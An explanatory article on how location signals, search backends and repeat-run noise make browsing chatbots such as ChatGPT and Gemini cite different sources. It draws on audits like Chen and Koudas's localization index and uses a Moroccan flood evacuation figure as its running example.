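# Regional search differences in browsing chatbots, and how to separate them from the model's own answers

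## How a browsing assistant turns a question into a sourced answer

A browsing assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a chatbot that can search the web and write its answer from the pages it finds. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and retains much factual knowledge from it, up to a cutoff date. Search supplies what came later or what the model never learned. In the general technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes its answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues and credits it with reducing a model's reliance on its fixed internal memory.

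When an assistant searches the web, its answer depends on which pages the search returns, and a search can return different pages to different people. When two assistants state different facts, or one assistant states different facts in two countries, the cause may lie in the models or in the pages. For example, one company's chatbot may give a lower casualty count than another's because each found a different newspaper, but a journalist might attribute the difference to how the companies trained their models.

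One case will serve as the example throughout. Over fourteen days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six commercial assistants multiple-choice questions, in six languages, drawn from same-day BBC reporting. One Arabic question asked how many residents of Ksar el-Kebir, a city in Morocco, the authorities had to evacuate as a precaution during the floods of late January. BBC Arabic had reported around 180,000, about 70 percent of the city's population. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the number as approximately 50,000 and cited two outlets with that figure in their headlines. Suppose a second assistant had answered 180,000. The difference could have arisen at several points.

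### From the question to the citations

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts, mathematics or similar topics. Google describes the same step for Gemini, which judges whether a search could improve the answer. OpenAI leaves the choice to the model in its newer programming interface, while the search models in its older one always search before answering. Developers can also influence the decision through the system prompt, the standing instructions an application places before the user's question. The same model may therefore search for one person and not for another if they use different applications.

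A question about a flood a few weeks old should trigger a search wherever it is asked. Without one, the model has little information to use, because GPT-5's knowledge ended in September 2024 and the latest cutoff among the six assistants was January 2025, a year before the flood.

Next the model writes its search queries, usually not in the user's own words, and the user typically doesn't see them. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher asking about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, based on the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". A small early difference can therefore grow with each search. For the flood, one assistant might search in Arabic for the number of evacuees and another in English for news of flooding in Morocco.

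The query goes to the search backend, which is the search engine, index and ranking system that returns pages to the assistant. The index is the engine's store of pages it has already collected, and a page outside it cannot appear in the results. The engine then ranks the stored pages. Assistants can differ in which engine they use, how much of the Moroccan press it has stored, and how recently it visited those sites. Developers can also narrow the results. With OpenAI's tool, for example, they can allow up to 100 websites or block up to 100, and they can restrict the tool to cached pages. If a count changes daily, a cached page could show an outdated number.

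Some assistants then open individual pages. OpenAI logs searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and supports the last two only in its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A three-level setting controls how much text from the results reaches the model. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run a short program that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text it can consider at once. A figure deep in an article may therefore reach the model under one of these procedures but not under another. A publisher may also block the assistant's crawler, in which case the assistant has to rely on another source's account of the story.

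Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Given identical pages, one model might report the largest figure, another the first it found, and a third both, with their dates. A model can also override the pages with its own judgment. Suzgun and colleagues call this "inference override" and attribute to it 123 of the 1,497 errors they classified. Gemini 3 Pro did it more than the other models. Three language models assigned the error labels by vote and were unanimous on only 54.5 percent of the errors, so the count is rough.

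The citations record only part of this process. OpenAI explains that inline citations show only the most relevant references, and that the full list of URLs the model consulted is often longer. Comparing the footnotes of two answers may therefore miss some of the sources behind each one.

### How location gets in

An application can tell the assistant where the user is (the declared location). Anthropic's search tool, for example, accepts a city, region, country or time zone. A service can also infer the user's location from the internet address that a request comes from (the network location). OpenAI states that ChatGPT collects general location information this way and may pass it to outside search providers. A network location can also reach the model as a declared one. Duck.ai, a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo, has an optional setting that guesses the nearest city from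 the user's internet address and shares it with the company that runs the model.

Once the system has a user's location, that location can affect the search at two stages. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) distinguishes between the model writing the place into its queries and the search backend adjusting the results by itself when the query names no place. In the paper's audit, ChatGPT with a declared location of Boise turned "credit unions in my area" into a query that named Boise and Idaho. The query log shows this kind of change but not the backend's adjustment, so a tester who checks only the queries can wrongly conclude that location played no part.

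A model may assume a location even when the developer sets none. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer davidg707 reported that merely making the web search tool available, with no location set, led the model to place the user in the United States. According to the model's output, an instruction gave the user's estimated location as the United States. Sending a location object with no place in it stopped the behaviour. A reply in the thread said the default was expected. Another OpenAI developer page describes a search setting where the search receives no location if the developer omits it. The two accounts may describe different products, or one may describe what the model reads and the other what the search engine receives. A tester therefore has to record what the application sent.

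The language of the question is a third route by which regional differences can reach an answer. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered ten percent. BBC Hindi had reported seven percent, while Suzgun and colleagues note that English-language maritime reports put it at ten to twelve. Language is distinct from location, but comparing a Hindi speaker in Delhi with an English speaker in Chicago changes both. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their requests from servers in the United States, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the Hindi searches towards English sources. For the same reason, their data cannot show whether the flood question, sent from Rabat in the same Arabic words, would have turned up the higher figure.

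Account region, the country a provider has on file for a user, could also matter, since a provider may sell different products or apply different rules in different countries. That possibility is a reason to hold account region fixed in a test, but not evidence that it affects answers. Account type is a documented concern, because OpenAI says it sends queries from Enterprise and Edu workspaces to Bing without the user's account identifiers or IP address.

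### What counts as a disagreement

Factual divergence means that two answers contradict each other on a claim whose truth does not depend on where the user is. For example, the number of people the authorities had evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir by a given day is the same for a reader in Rabat and a reader in Toronto, so answers of 50,000 and 180,000 cannot both be right.

The "given day" matters, though, because the number of evacuees grows over time and 50,000 may have been a correct early count. Suzgun and colleagues do not give the dates of the two articles that GPT-5 cited, so we can't tell whether this explains the difference. If the dates do differ, the two news reports are compatible, but the two answers still conflict because both claim to give the total for the whole episode. A tester should check which date, unit and population each answer refers to before calling a difference factual.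 The same applies to the seafarer figures, since the seven percent and the ten percent may rest on different years or different definitions of a mariner.

Local variation occurs when answers differ between places and each is correct for its own place. "How much is sales tax on a car" has one right answer in Oregon and another in Illinois. In Chen and Koudas's audit, ChatGPT named Idaho Central when a user in Boise asked about local credit unions, and London Mutual when a user in London did. Giving both users the same list would have failed one of them. A study that counts every changed answer as a contradiction will therefore count many correct local answers as disagreements.

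Other differences don't change the facts in an answer. Two assistants can cite entirely different outlets and still reach the same answer. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, yet it correctly answered 90.4 percent of the questions drawn from BBC articles. Answers can also frame the same facts differently. One might lead with 180,000 people forced from their homes and another with a precaution that moved 70 percent of a city out of danger. That choice may strongly affect how a reader feels about the Moroccan authorities. Overlap between source lists is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure agreement on the facts.

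### Rival explanations

In the earlier example, one assistant answers 50,000 and the other 180,000, and checking the dates does not resolve the conflict. The assistants may have found different pages, as their citations suggest. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 32.7 percent of the errors they classified to a relevant source whose details differed from those in the target article.

Differences in the models' stored knowledge could also explain why their answers differ. In February 2026, stored knowledge was very unlikely to have supplied a figure for the flood, because all the models' training cutoffs fell before it. A model trained since then may well have learned one of the two figures and repeat it whatever the search returns.

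The models may also differ in disposition, meaning what each tends to assert, omit or refuse given the same evidence. One possible example is an answer Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave about the television series *Heated Rivalry*, whose budget the BBC had reported as less than C$5m an episode, or US$3.6m. Claude found two sources that gave five million Canadian dollars and one that gave "about $3.6 million". It chose the last as the most specific and answered C$3.6m, although the right number was among its search results. A preference for specific-looking figures would be a disposition, but one answer is far too little to establish that Claude has it.

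The product around the model also affects the answer. Companies add safety filters, administrators can restrict which sites the assistant searches, and system prompts differ. Of the companies whose assistants Suzgun and colleagues tested, only xAI and Anthropic publish their system prompts in a form that can be quoted. xAI writes that Grok's knowledge has no strict cutoff, while Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff and tells it to state when it is not certain. Given the same two flood reports, instructions like these could plausibly lead one model to give an unqualified number and another to hedge.

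A difference between two assistants' answers may also be due to chance. The same assistant under identical settings can answer the same question differently, and this variation, called repeat-run noise, can be large. When Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT the same request for something nearby twice, the two answers shared only 23 percent of the businesses they recommended. Factual answers may well vary less than recommendations, but anyone who asks each assistant only once can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

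An ordinary side-by-side comparison, in which someone types one question into two products and reads the answers, changes all of these things at once. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the products in their study differed in system prompt, training data, search index, ranking, available tools and the settings that govern how the model picks its words, and that any one of these could account for differences as large as those they measured. Giving every product the same system prompt would remove one of these causes but would not separate the effects of training data from those of search. The comparison would also need mixed cases, in which the first assistant's model answers from the second assistant's pages, and the reverse. Asking more questions of the same kind would average out some of the chance variation but would not separate the other causes.

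Search and the model are not fully separate, because the model writes the queries and chooses which results to use. If one assistant found only the 50,000 figure because its model had searched in English, its answer came from the pages it found, but the model's choice of language determined which pages those were. A claim that search caused a disagreement therefore has to specify whether the cause was the pages or the model's choices that led to them.

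The recorded answer can also mislead. In its reply to the flood question, GPT-5 wrote 50,000, which was not one of the five options, and then selected the option for 10,000. A spreadsheet of selected options would show a number that appears in neither of the headlines GPT-5 cited.

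## Testing whether the user's location changes the sources

The user's location is convenient to test first, because a tester can change only the place and keep the assistant, the question and its language fixed. But asking once from each place isn't enough, because the sources vary from run to run and would differ somewhat between Rabat and Toronto even if location had no effect.

The tester therefore sends the flood question twice from Rabat and twice from Toronto, with identical settings and a new conversation each time. Comparing the two answers from the same city shows how much the sources vary by chance. Differences between the cities include both this chance variation and any effect of location, so subtracting the chance variation leaves the effect of location. All four requests should go out close together, since a newspaper might publish a new count of evacuees between a request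 on Monday and one on Tuesday.

### Calculating the effect

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists of sources overlap:

J(A, B) = sources that appear in both lists ÷ different sources in the two lists combined

It is 1 if the lists contain the same sources, in any order, and 0 if they have none in common. Chen and Koudas use it to define the localization index:

localization index = average overlap between identical requests − average overlap between requests from different places

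An index of zero means that location has no effect beyond repeat-run noise. Here is a small example with invented news sites:

| Request | Sites the answer cites |
|---|---|
| Rabat, first | Atlas Wire, Rabat Courier, Gharb Today |
| Rabat, second | Atlas Wire, Rabat Courier, Loukkos Post |
| Toronto, first | Atlas Wire, Ontario Herald, World Desk |
| Toronto, second | Atlas Wire, Ontario Herald, Flood Monitor |

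The two Rabat answers cite four sites between them and share two, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The overlap between the two Toronto answers is also 0.5. The first Rabat answer and the first Toronto answer share only Atlas Wire, out of five sites, so their overlap is 0.2, as is the overlap between the second answers from each city. The localization index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Half the sites fail to match even when the city stays the same, so someone who asked only once from each city would find an overlap of 0.2 and might wrongly blame location for the whole mismatch.

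Chen and Koudas compare websites rather than individual pages, which is reasonable for their purpose but can hide the difference that matters in the flood case. If Atlas Wire published an early article with a count of 50,000 evacuees and a later one with 180,000, two answers could cite the same site and still contradict each other. A tester who wants to explain why answers differ on a fact should save the full address of each page and calculate the overlap both by website and by page.

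The index also can't exceed the overlap between identical requests, because the overlap between places can't fall below zero. For example, the businesses ChatGPT recommended overlapped by 23 percent when it was asked twice for something nearby, but by 4 percent when Chen and Koudas changed the declared location. The difference is only 0.19, even though most of the overlap disappeared. A noisy assistant will therefore tend to have a low index even if location affects it strongly, so a study should report the overlap between identical requests next to the index.

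One question is too few to test whether location changes the sources. Chen and Koudas calculate the index for each question and average it over a group of questions. They then estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing the questions at random many times and recording how much the average changes. The 95 percent confidence intervals below come from that procedure.

### The noise baseline in earlier audits of web search

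Measuring noise with duplicate requests comes from audits of ordinary search engines. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested which features of a user change Google's results. In each experiment, they set up two accounts identically and treated any difference between their results as noise. To test location, they sent 120 queries a day for a week through machines in ten US states, with two accounts using the machine in Massachusetts. Results from different states overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.91, clearly less than results from the two Massachusetts accounts. The order changed more, with an average of about two edits needed to turn one state's list into another's.

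They also removed as much noise as they could before measuring the rest. All the accounts searched at the same moment and reached the same Google data centre, since different centres could return different results. The accounts waited 11 minutes between searches, because Google used a recent search to interpret the next one. For example, a search from Boston for "urban outfitters" right after "hawaii" returned pages about the clothing shop in Hawaii. The equivalent precaution for a browsing assistant is to start a new conversation for every request and turn off any memory feature.

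Of the features tested, including age, gender, browser and search history, only the IP address and being logged in had a measurable effect. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, found the same for Bing.

In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues tested the effect of location alone. They sent 240 queries to the mobile version of Google Search from 59 simulated places, ranging from voting districts about a mile apart in one Ohio county to the centres of 22 US states. They sent each query twice at the same moment from every place. For local queries such as "school", two identical requests often returned substantially different results. After subtracting this noise, they found that 18 to 34 percent of the results for local queries varied with location. For politicians' names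 and controversial topics, the differences were too close to the noise to attribute confidently to location.

Researchers simulated searches from different places by giving Google false GPS coordinates, so they had to check that Google wasn't using the IP address instead. They sent queries with the same coordinates from 50 machines around the United States, and 94 percent of the results were identical, which suggests that Google relied mainly on the coordinates. Anyone auditing a browsing assistant needs a similar check, because assistants may differ in which location signal they use.

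### ChatGPT and Gemini use different location signals

Chen and Koudas applied the method to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2026. They wrote 300 questions in English on ten commercial topics, such as insurance, dining and cars, without naming a place in any of them. They divided the questions into three groups of 100. Near-me questions ask for something nearby ("best plumber near me"). Place-dependent questions ask about something that varies from place to place, such as the sales tax on a car. Not-local questions, such as "best robot vacuum", have answers that don't depend on place.

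The first experiment varied the declared location. The researchers sent every question to GPT-5.4 mini, a small ChatGPT model, with each of 19 declared cities and also with no location. Fifteen of the cities were in the United States, and the others were London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin. They asked everything twice, then repeated the whole experiment with "Search the web:" in front of each question so that every answer would have sources. This produced 24,000 answers, all collected from the same network.

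In the second experiment, the researchers declared no location and varied the network location instead. They sent the questions to ChatGPT and a small Gemini model from their own connection in Canada and through VPN exits in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A VPN (virtual private network) routes traffic through a computer elsewhere so that it seems to come from there. Three days later, they asked the questions again from the Canadian connection to see how much the sources had changed with time. The experiment added 7,200 answers, for a total of 31,200.

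| Localization index of cited websites | Near me | Place-dependent | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared location, two US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared location, two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, network location, two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, network location, two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's sources changed with the declared city but not with the network. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network, but the city made no detectable difference, with an index of 0.00 (interval −0.03 to 0.04) for New York and Los Angeles. Gemini's API accepts declared coordinates, but they had no effect in a pilot.

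The most relevant figure for factual questions is Gemini's index of 0.23 for non-local questions (interval 0.20 to 0.27). Two people in different countries who ask Gemini about robot vacuums will tend to get answers drawn from different websites, even though neither has asked about a place. The passage of time doesn't explain this, because the Canadian connection gave an index of only 0.05 for the same questions after three days. Some of the variation may be useful, since shops in Britain and Australia sell different vacuums. But if Google's search backend treats news the same way, readers in Rabat and Toronto could get different reports of the same flood.

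The size of the effect for ChatGPT depended heavily on the topic. Between US cities, the index for place-dependent questions was 0.57 on public services, where the answers cited each state's government sites, and 0.02 on telecom and utilities, where they cited national carriers and regulators. Each figure is based on ten questions, so they are only indicative, but they show that an average over mixed questions can hide a very large effect on some topics and almost none on others.

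For near-me questions, the distance between cities made little difference. Pairs of US cities within 1,000 km of each other had an index of 0.13, and pairs over 3,000 km apart had an index of 0.14. Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that differences in Google's results grew with distance, but the largest jump was between districts a mile apart and counties about 100 miles apart. The two findings are compatible because all the cities in the ChatGPT test were farther apart than that, with the closest pair separated by 293 km (about 180 miles).

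When ChatGPT had no declared location, its sources overlapped more with those for the US cities (0.25) than with those for the foreign cities (0.10), which fits the developer's report in *Models are told the user is in the USA*. It also replied to 63 percent of near-me questions by asking for a ZIP code or city, compared with 4 percent when it had a location. A tester who uses "no location" as a baseline is therefore comparing Rabat with an unspecified place in the United States, and many of the baseline answers may have no sources to compare.

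### Separating the model's queries from the search backend

Chen and Koudas read the model's search queries to find out how much of the effect of a declared location comes from the queries and how much from the search backend. ChatGPT named the place in all of its searches for near-me questions, 48 percent of those for place-dependent questions, and none of those for not-local questions.

Chen and Koudas then selected pairs of answers in which neither answer's queries named its location. The sources still differed, with an index of 0.17 (interval 0.09 to 0.25). For example, when a user in Boise asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited a gardening service at Oregon State University, in the neighbouring state. Because the queries named no place, they attribute this difference to the backend. When both answers' queries named the place, the index rose to 0.37.

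The 0.20 difference between 0.37 and 0.17 can't all be attributed to the model's queries, because the model decided which searches named a place. It probably named one for the questions where place mattered most, which would have had a higher index anyway. Even the 0.17 may not come entirely from the backend, since a query can imply a location without naming it, as a search for "No Frills" (a Canadian supermarket) would. To isolate the backend's effect, a tester would have to get the assistant to run exactly the same query with two different locations, and check in the log that it had.

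The study does not report the same split for Gemini. According to the query log, Gemini named the country in only 4 percent of its answers to non-local questions, yet its sources for those questions differed between countries by 0.23. Most of that difference therefore probably arises in Google's search backend.

### How far the results reach

The study measured which websites the assistants cited and which businesses they recommended. It did not check whether the answers contradicted each other, so an index of 0.43 doesn't mean that 43 percent of the facts changed, or that any did. For Gemini's not-local questions, the index was 0.07 for recommended businesses, brands and products, compared with 0.23 for websites. Part of that gap may reflect noisier lists of names, which lower the index's ceiling, but it could also arise because different websites often recommend the same products.

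None of the questions was about news or politics, and it isn't clear which group the flood question would resemble. Its correct answer is the same everywhere, like that of a not-local question, but it concerns a city with its own newspapers. The older audits don't settle this. Hannak and colleagues found that news and politics were among the most personalized topics on Google for real users, while Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that location had almost no effect on results for controversial topics.

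Using small models is less of a concern, at least for ChatGPT. On a sample of 60 questions at six locations, the full-size GPT-5.4 had indices of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.11 for the three groups, compared with 0.23, 0.31 and 0.07 for the small model. There was no such check for Gemini.

A bigger concern is that Chen and Koudas used the programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may handle location differently. In a small test for iAfrica on 23 November 2026, Lukman Yunusa asked ChatGPT and Gemini three business questions, first from Nigeria and then through a VPN exit in France. Asked how a small business should accept online payments, ChatGPT recommended Nigerian providers such as Paystack and Flutterwave on the Nigerian connection, and Stripe, Mollie, SumUp and PayPal on the French one. So the ChatGPT app responded to the network, unlike the programming interface. This fits OpenAI's statement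 that ChatGPT collects general location from the internet address. Yunusa saved just over 30 answers on a single day and describes the results as patterns worth checking. But the payment lists barely varied within each country, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same test shows why a tester should use several kinds of question. When Yunusa asked for the best project management tool for a small agency, all ten answers named the same three products, whatever the country, and none of their sources seemed to target Nigeria or France. For online shops, one Gemini answer from each country cited the same general guide, and four of the five platforms they recommended were the same. When Gemini also found Nigerian guides, it added Nigerian platforms. A few dozen answers are too few to establish that the pages caused the lists to differ, but location may well have little effect when the assistant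 finds the same pages in both places.

### A check across five American cities

An earlier study found no effect of location on how often another Google product, AI Overviews, appeared. These are written summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 528 queries about pregnancy and baby care in September 2024, with simulated coordinates in New York, Kansas City, San Francisco, Houston and Madison. An overview appeared for 90.7 to 92.6 percent of queries, depending on the city. If location had no effect, chance would produce differences at least that large 84 percent of the time (p = 0.84).

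Two annotators also judged whether each city's overview was consistent with the one from a reference city, using a random sample of 100 queries. Consistency again did not differ significantly between cities (p = 0.33). This is closer to a test of factual divergence than counting websites is, because the annotators read what the overviews claimed.

The two studies would agree if Google localizes by country and not by city. Gemini's sources were the same in New York and Los Angeles apart from noise, and all five cities in the earlier study were in one country. But the earlier result has other possible explanations. Advice about pregnancy doesn't depend on the city, so even an assistant that follows the declared city closely might show no difference. ChatGPT follows it closely, and its index for non-local questions between US cities was 0.00. AI Overviews also may not have used the simulated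 coordinates, just as Gemini's programming interface didn't use the declared ones, and then the five cities would effectively have been one place.

The appendix describes no repeated searches from the same city, so the content comparison has no noise baseline. The statistical test, as described, checks whether some cities agreed with the reference city more often than others did, so it would have found nothing if all of them had disagreed with it equally often. The result is therefore consistent with country-level localization but is weak evidence for it. Running the same pregnancy queries twice from each of several countries would be far more informative.

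### Setting the location correctly

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a developer declare an approximate location for the search tool. OpenAI accepts a country, city, region and time zone, with the country as a two-letter code and the city and region as free text. Anthropic accepts the same four fields and requires at least one. It rejects country codes it doesn't support, so a study of many countries should first check that it can declare them all. The documentation of chatlas, a programming library from Posit, lists only OpenAI and Claude as supporting the location setting, which is consistent with the finding that Gemini's declared coordinates had no effect. Chen and Koudas did not test Claude, so a tester can't assume from the documentation alone that it responds to a declared city as ChatGPT does.

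Setting only one of the two signals leads to predictable errors. Suppose that a tester in Toronto wants to know what ChatGPT and Gemini tell people in Rabat, and uses the programming interfaces. If the October 2026 results also hold for Morocco, which was not among the places tested, the requests would produce answers for these places:

| What the tester sets | ChatGPT's location | Gemini's location |
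|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | Unspecified US user | Canada |
| Declared location in Rabat only | Rabat | Canada |
| VPN exit in Morocco only | Unspecified US user | Morocco |
| Both | Rabat | Morocco |

A tester who set only the declared location would be comparing ChatGPT in Rabat with Gemini in Canada, and might attribute the difference in sources to the models. If the tester used only the VPN, Gemini's sources would change while ChatGPT's stayed the same, and the tester might conclude that location has no effect on ChatGPT. The problem is harder to notice in studies that set neither signal. Two teams in different countries could ask Gemini the same questions and get different sources without knowing why.

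A VPN can also make the tester appear to be in the wrong place. Hannak and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and Google gave nine of them British results, probably because a database listed their IP addresses as British. Hu and colleagues used simulated coordinates because their manual checks showed that Google's results did not reliably match the location of a VPN or proxy server. Chen and Koudas note that their VPN exits have data-centre IP addresses and that Gemini may localize more finely for home connections. If Google could not tell which city those exits were in, that alone might explain why the results for New York and Los Angeles looked the same.

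A VPN does not conceal everything either. Hannak and colleagues also recruited 200 people who searched while logged in to their Google accounts, and routed all their traffic through a single IP address. Google still showed some of them shops near their real locations. Testers should therefore use a new account or none, and should confirm the location before each session. A "near me" question is a simple check, because a Gemini session that is supposed to be in Morocco should not recommend Canadian shops. For OpenAI's tool, the response includes the location setting. The developer in the forum thread found the United States listed there, although the request had not mentioned it.

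The saved records also need to cover more than the citations. Chen and Koudas compared cited websites, so their index reflects both what the search returned and which pages the model cited. OpenAI's newer interface can return the complete list of pages the model consulted if the developer requests it, and a second index based on that list would come closer to measuring the effect of search alone. Anthropic's tool returns the search results by default, but testers should leave off a setting that removes some of them from the response. Testers can also require a search with OpenAI's tool, which is better than adding "Search the web:" to the question because the wording stays the same.

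To find out whether an assistant uses the declared location or the network location, the tester can make the two conflict, as Kliman-Silver and colleagues did with coordinates and internet addresses. For the flood question, the tester pairs a declared location of Rabat or Toronto with a network location in Morocco or Canada. Sending each of the four combinations twice takes eight requests per assistant. If the sources follow the declared city whatever the network, the assistant uses the declared location, while sources that follow the network whatever the declared city suggest it uses the network location. The tester also has to compare the evacuation figures. If the sources change with the place but all eight answers give 180,000, location does not explain why another assistant answered 50,000.

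## Testing what the search engine and the product version change

Two assistants that both receive Rabat as the user's location may still disagree about the flood because they use different search engines. One engine may have stored a recent count of evacuees, while the other has only an early one. Ideally, a tester would keep the same model and change only the search engine, but this is hard with a finished product because the company chooses the engine and may not describe it.

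### Which search engine an assistant uses

Public information about search suppliers is patchy. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may pass queries to outside search providers, and it names Bing when explaining how it handles Enterprise and Edu accounts. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT as relying on Bing and Gemini on Google, and adds that Grok reportedly uses no outside provider. The paper mentions this only in passing, and the companies may have changed suppliers since. For any other assistant, including Chinese and Russian ones, a tester should record the supplier as unknown unless the company currently names it. Knowing the supplier still doesn't explain how an assistant selects its sources, which OpenAI and Google do not fully document, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin,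 Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

A tester who suspects that ChatGPT gets its sources from Bing could send the same queries to Bing and compare the results. Microsoft used to sell Bing's results to developers through its Bing Search API, which they could also use to connect Bing to a model of their choice, but it retired the API in 2025. Testers can still read Bing's public results page with an automated browser, as Zhang and colleagues did, although that page may not match what Microsoft supplies to another company.

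Inferring the search supplier from a chatbot's citations can give a badly wrong answer. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked what share of each assistant's cited sources appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. The share was 21 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 37 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. A tester relying on these figures would guess that Claude and Perplexity used Google and that Google's own assistant did not. Gemini's sources probably differ because the model writes its own queries and then picks from the results.

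Zhang and colleagues make a weaker inference of the same kind. They measured how concentrated ChatGPT's citations were on a few websites. This concentration differed significantly from that of Google's results but not from that of Bing's, and they suggest this is because ChatGPT relies on Bing. However, two search engines can be equally concentrated on entirely different websites, so the test can't identify which engine supplies ChatGPT's results.

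### How much the cited sources overlap

Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search tools (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search) with the first page of results from Google and Bing. They used 55,936 queries, most of them built from topics trending in the United States between 16 July and 10 August 2025. Of all the websites in the data, 38 percent came up in both the AI tools and the ordinary search engines, and 37 percent came up only in the AI tools.

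Those percentages pool all the queries, so a website counts as shared even if ChatGPT cited it for one question and Google listed it for another. For individual queries, the average overlap between any AI tool and either search engine was below 40 percent. This is partly because the AI tools cited an average of only 3.4 websites per answer, while the search engines returned 7.3. At those averages, the Jaccard index would be only 0.47 even if every cited website also appeared in the search results.

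The number of sources explains little in a later comparison of three Google products, because all three returned about nine per query. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected the AI Overviews that Google showed. They compared individual pages for the 7,439 queries where all three products gave sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues instead compared websites, using 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots. They asked the ChatGPT and Gemini apps each question three times, through internet connections in the Netherlands.

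| Sources compared | Collected | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary Google results | December 2025 | 0.18 (pages) |
| Gemini and ordinary Google results | December 2025 | 0.16 (pages) |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | December 2025 | 0.11 (pages) |
| ChatGPT app and Gemini app | September 2026 | 0.05 (websites) |
| ChatGPT app, same question twice | September 2026 | 0.26 (websites) |
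| Gemini app, same question twice | September 2026 | 0.30 (websites) |

The December figures show that two products can cite very different pages even when one company runs both and Google Search supplies the results. Grossman and colleagues report that repeated runs of one product differed far less than the products did from each other, so chance doesn't account for the low overlap. The September figures support the same conclusion for ChatGPT and Gemini. The overlap between the two apps was about a fifth of the overlap between runs of the same app, and they shared no website in 77 percent of the comparisons.

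But neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the search engine. Through OpenAI's programming interface, a search returned 37 pages per question on average, and the answer cited about three of them. If two models received the same 37 pages and each cited three at random, they would have no cited page in common 77 percent of the time, and their average Jaccard index would be 0.05. Real models don't choose at random, and two models that prefer the same kinds of page would overlap more. Still, the calculation shows that models can cite almost entirely different pages even when their search results are identical. To compare search engines, a tester needs the list of pages that each search returned. OpenAI's programming interface provides this list, but Gemini's does not.

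### Why different sources can still agree on the facts

Low overlap in cited sources is even weaker evidence that the answers differ on facts. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to cite the news agencies Reuters and AP, while Google and Bing favoured outlets such as CNN and USA Today. Newspapers and broadcasters often reprint agency reports or take figures from them. If one assistant cites an agency's report on the flood and another cites a newspaper that copied it, their sources have zero overlap even though both answer 180,000.

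Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer. Jin and colleagues scored the quality of the pages that assistants cited, and for nine systems they also recorded how often the answers to a set of research questions exactly matched the known answer. GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources but the lowest share of matching answers, at 5 percent. GPT-5 came first on both. The comparison is rough, because the source scores appear to be averages over all 100 questions in the benchmark, while the answers come from only 20 of them. It also doesn't separate the model's effect from the search engine's, since a stronger model may both choose better pages and read them more accurately.

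A tester therefore needs to record the number of evacuees reported in the answer and in each page it cites, along with each page's date.

### Keeping the model and changing the search tool

A stronger test runs the same model with two search tools. If answers differ more between the tools than between repeat runs with the same tool, the tool caused the difference. Repeating the test with a second model shows whether the effect depends on which model reads the results.

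Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with two versions of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, one that answers directly and one that reasons through intermediate steps first. Neither version has its own search engine, so a developer can attach any search tool. The researchers connected each version to Tavily and to Gensee, two commercial search services for AI models. Of the three such services they tested, Tavily had scored lowest and Gensee highest.

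They then scored the pages that the answers cited. A language model marked each page from one to five on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the website's reputation. The researchers had first calibrated the model on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. The total score, out of 100, gives the three content measures one and a half times the weight of the other five.

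| Model | Search tool | Published total | Total from the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| Direct answers | Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning | Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |

The last column is there because the published totals don't follow from the eight scores printed beside them. The discrepancy affects the paper's main conclusion, that a simple model with a good search tool outperforms a reasoning model with a worse one. That conclusion depends on a lead of 0.2 points, and the order reverses under the stated formula, though the two are practically tied either way.

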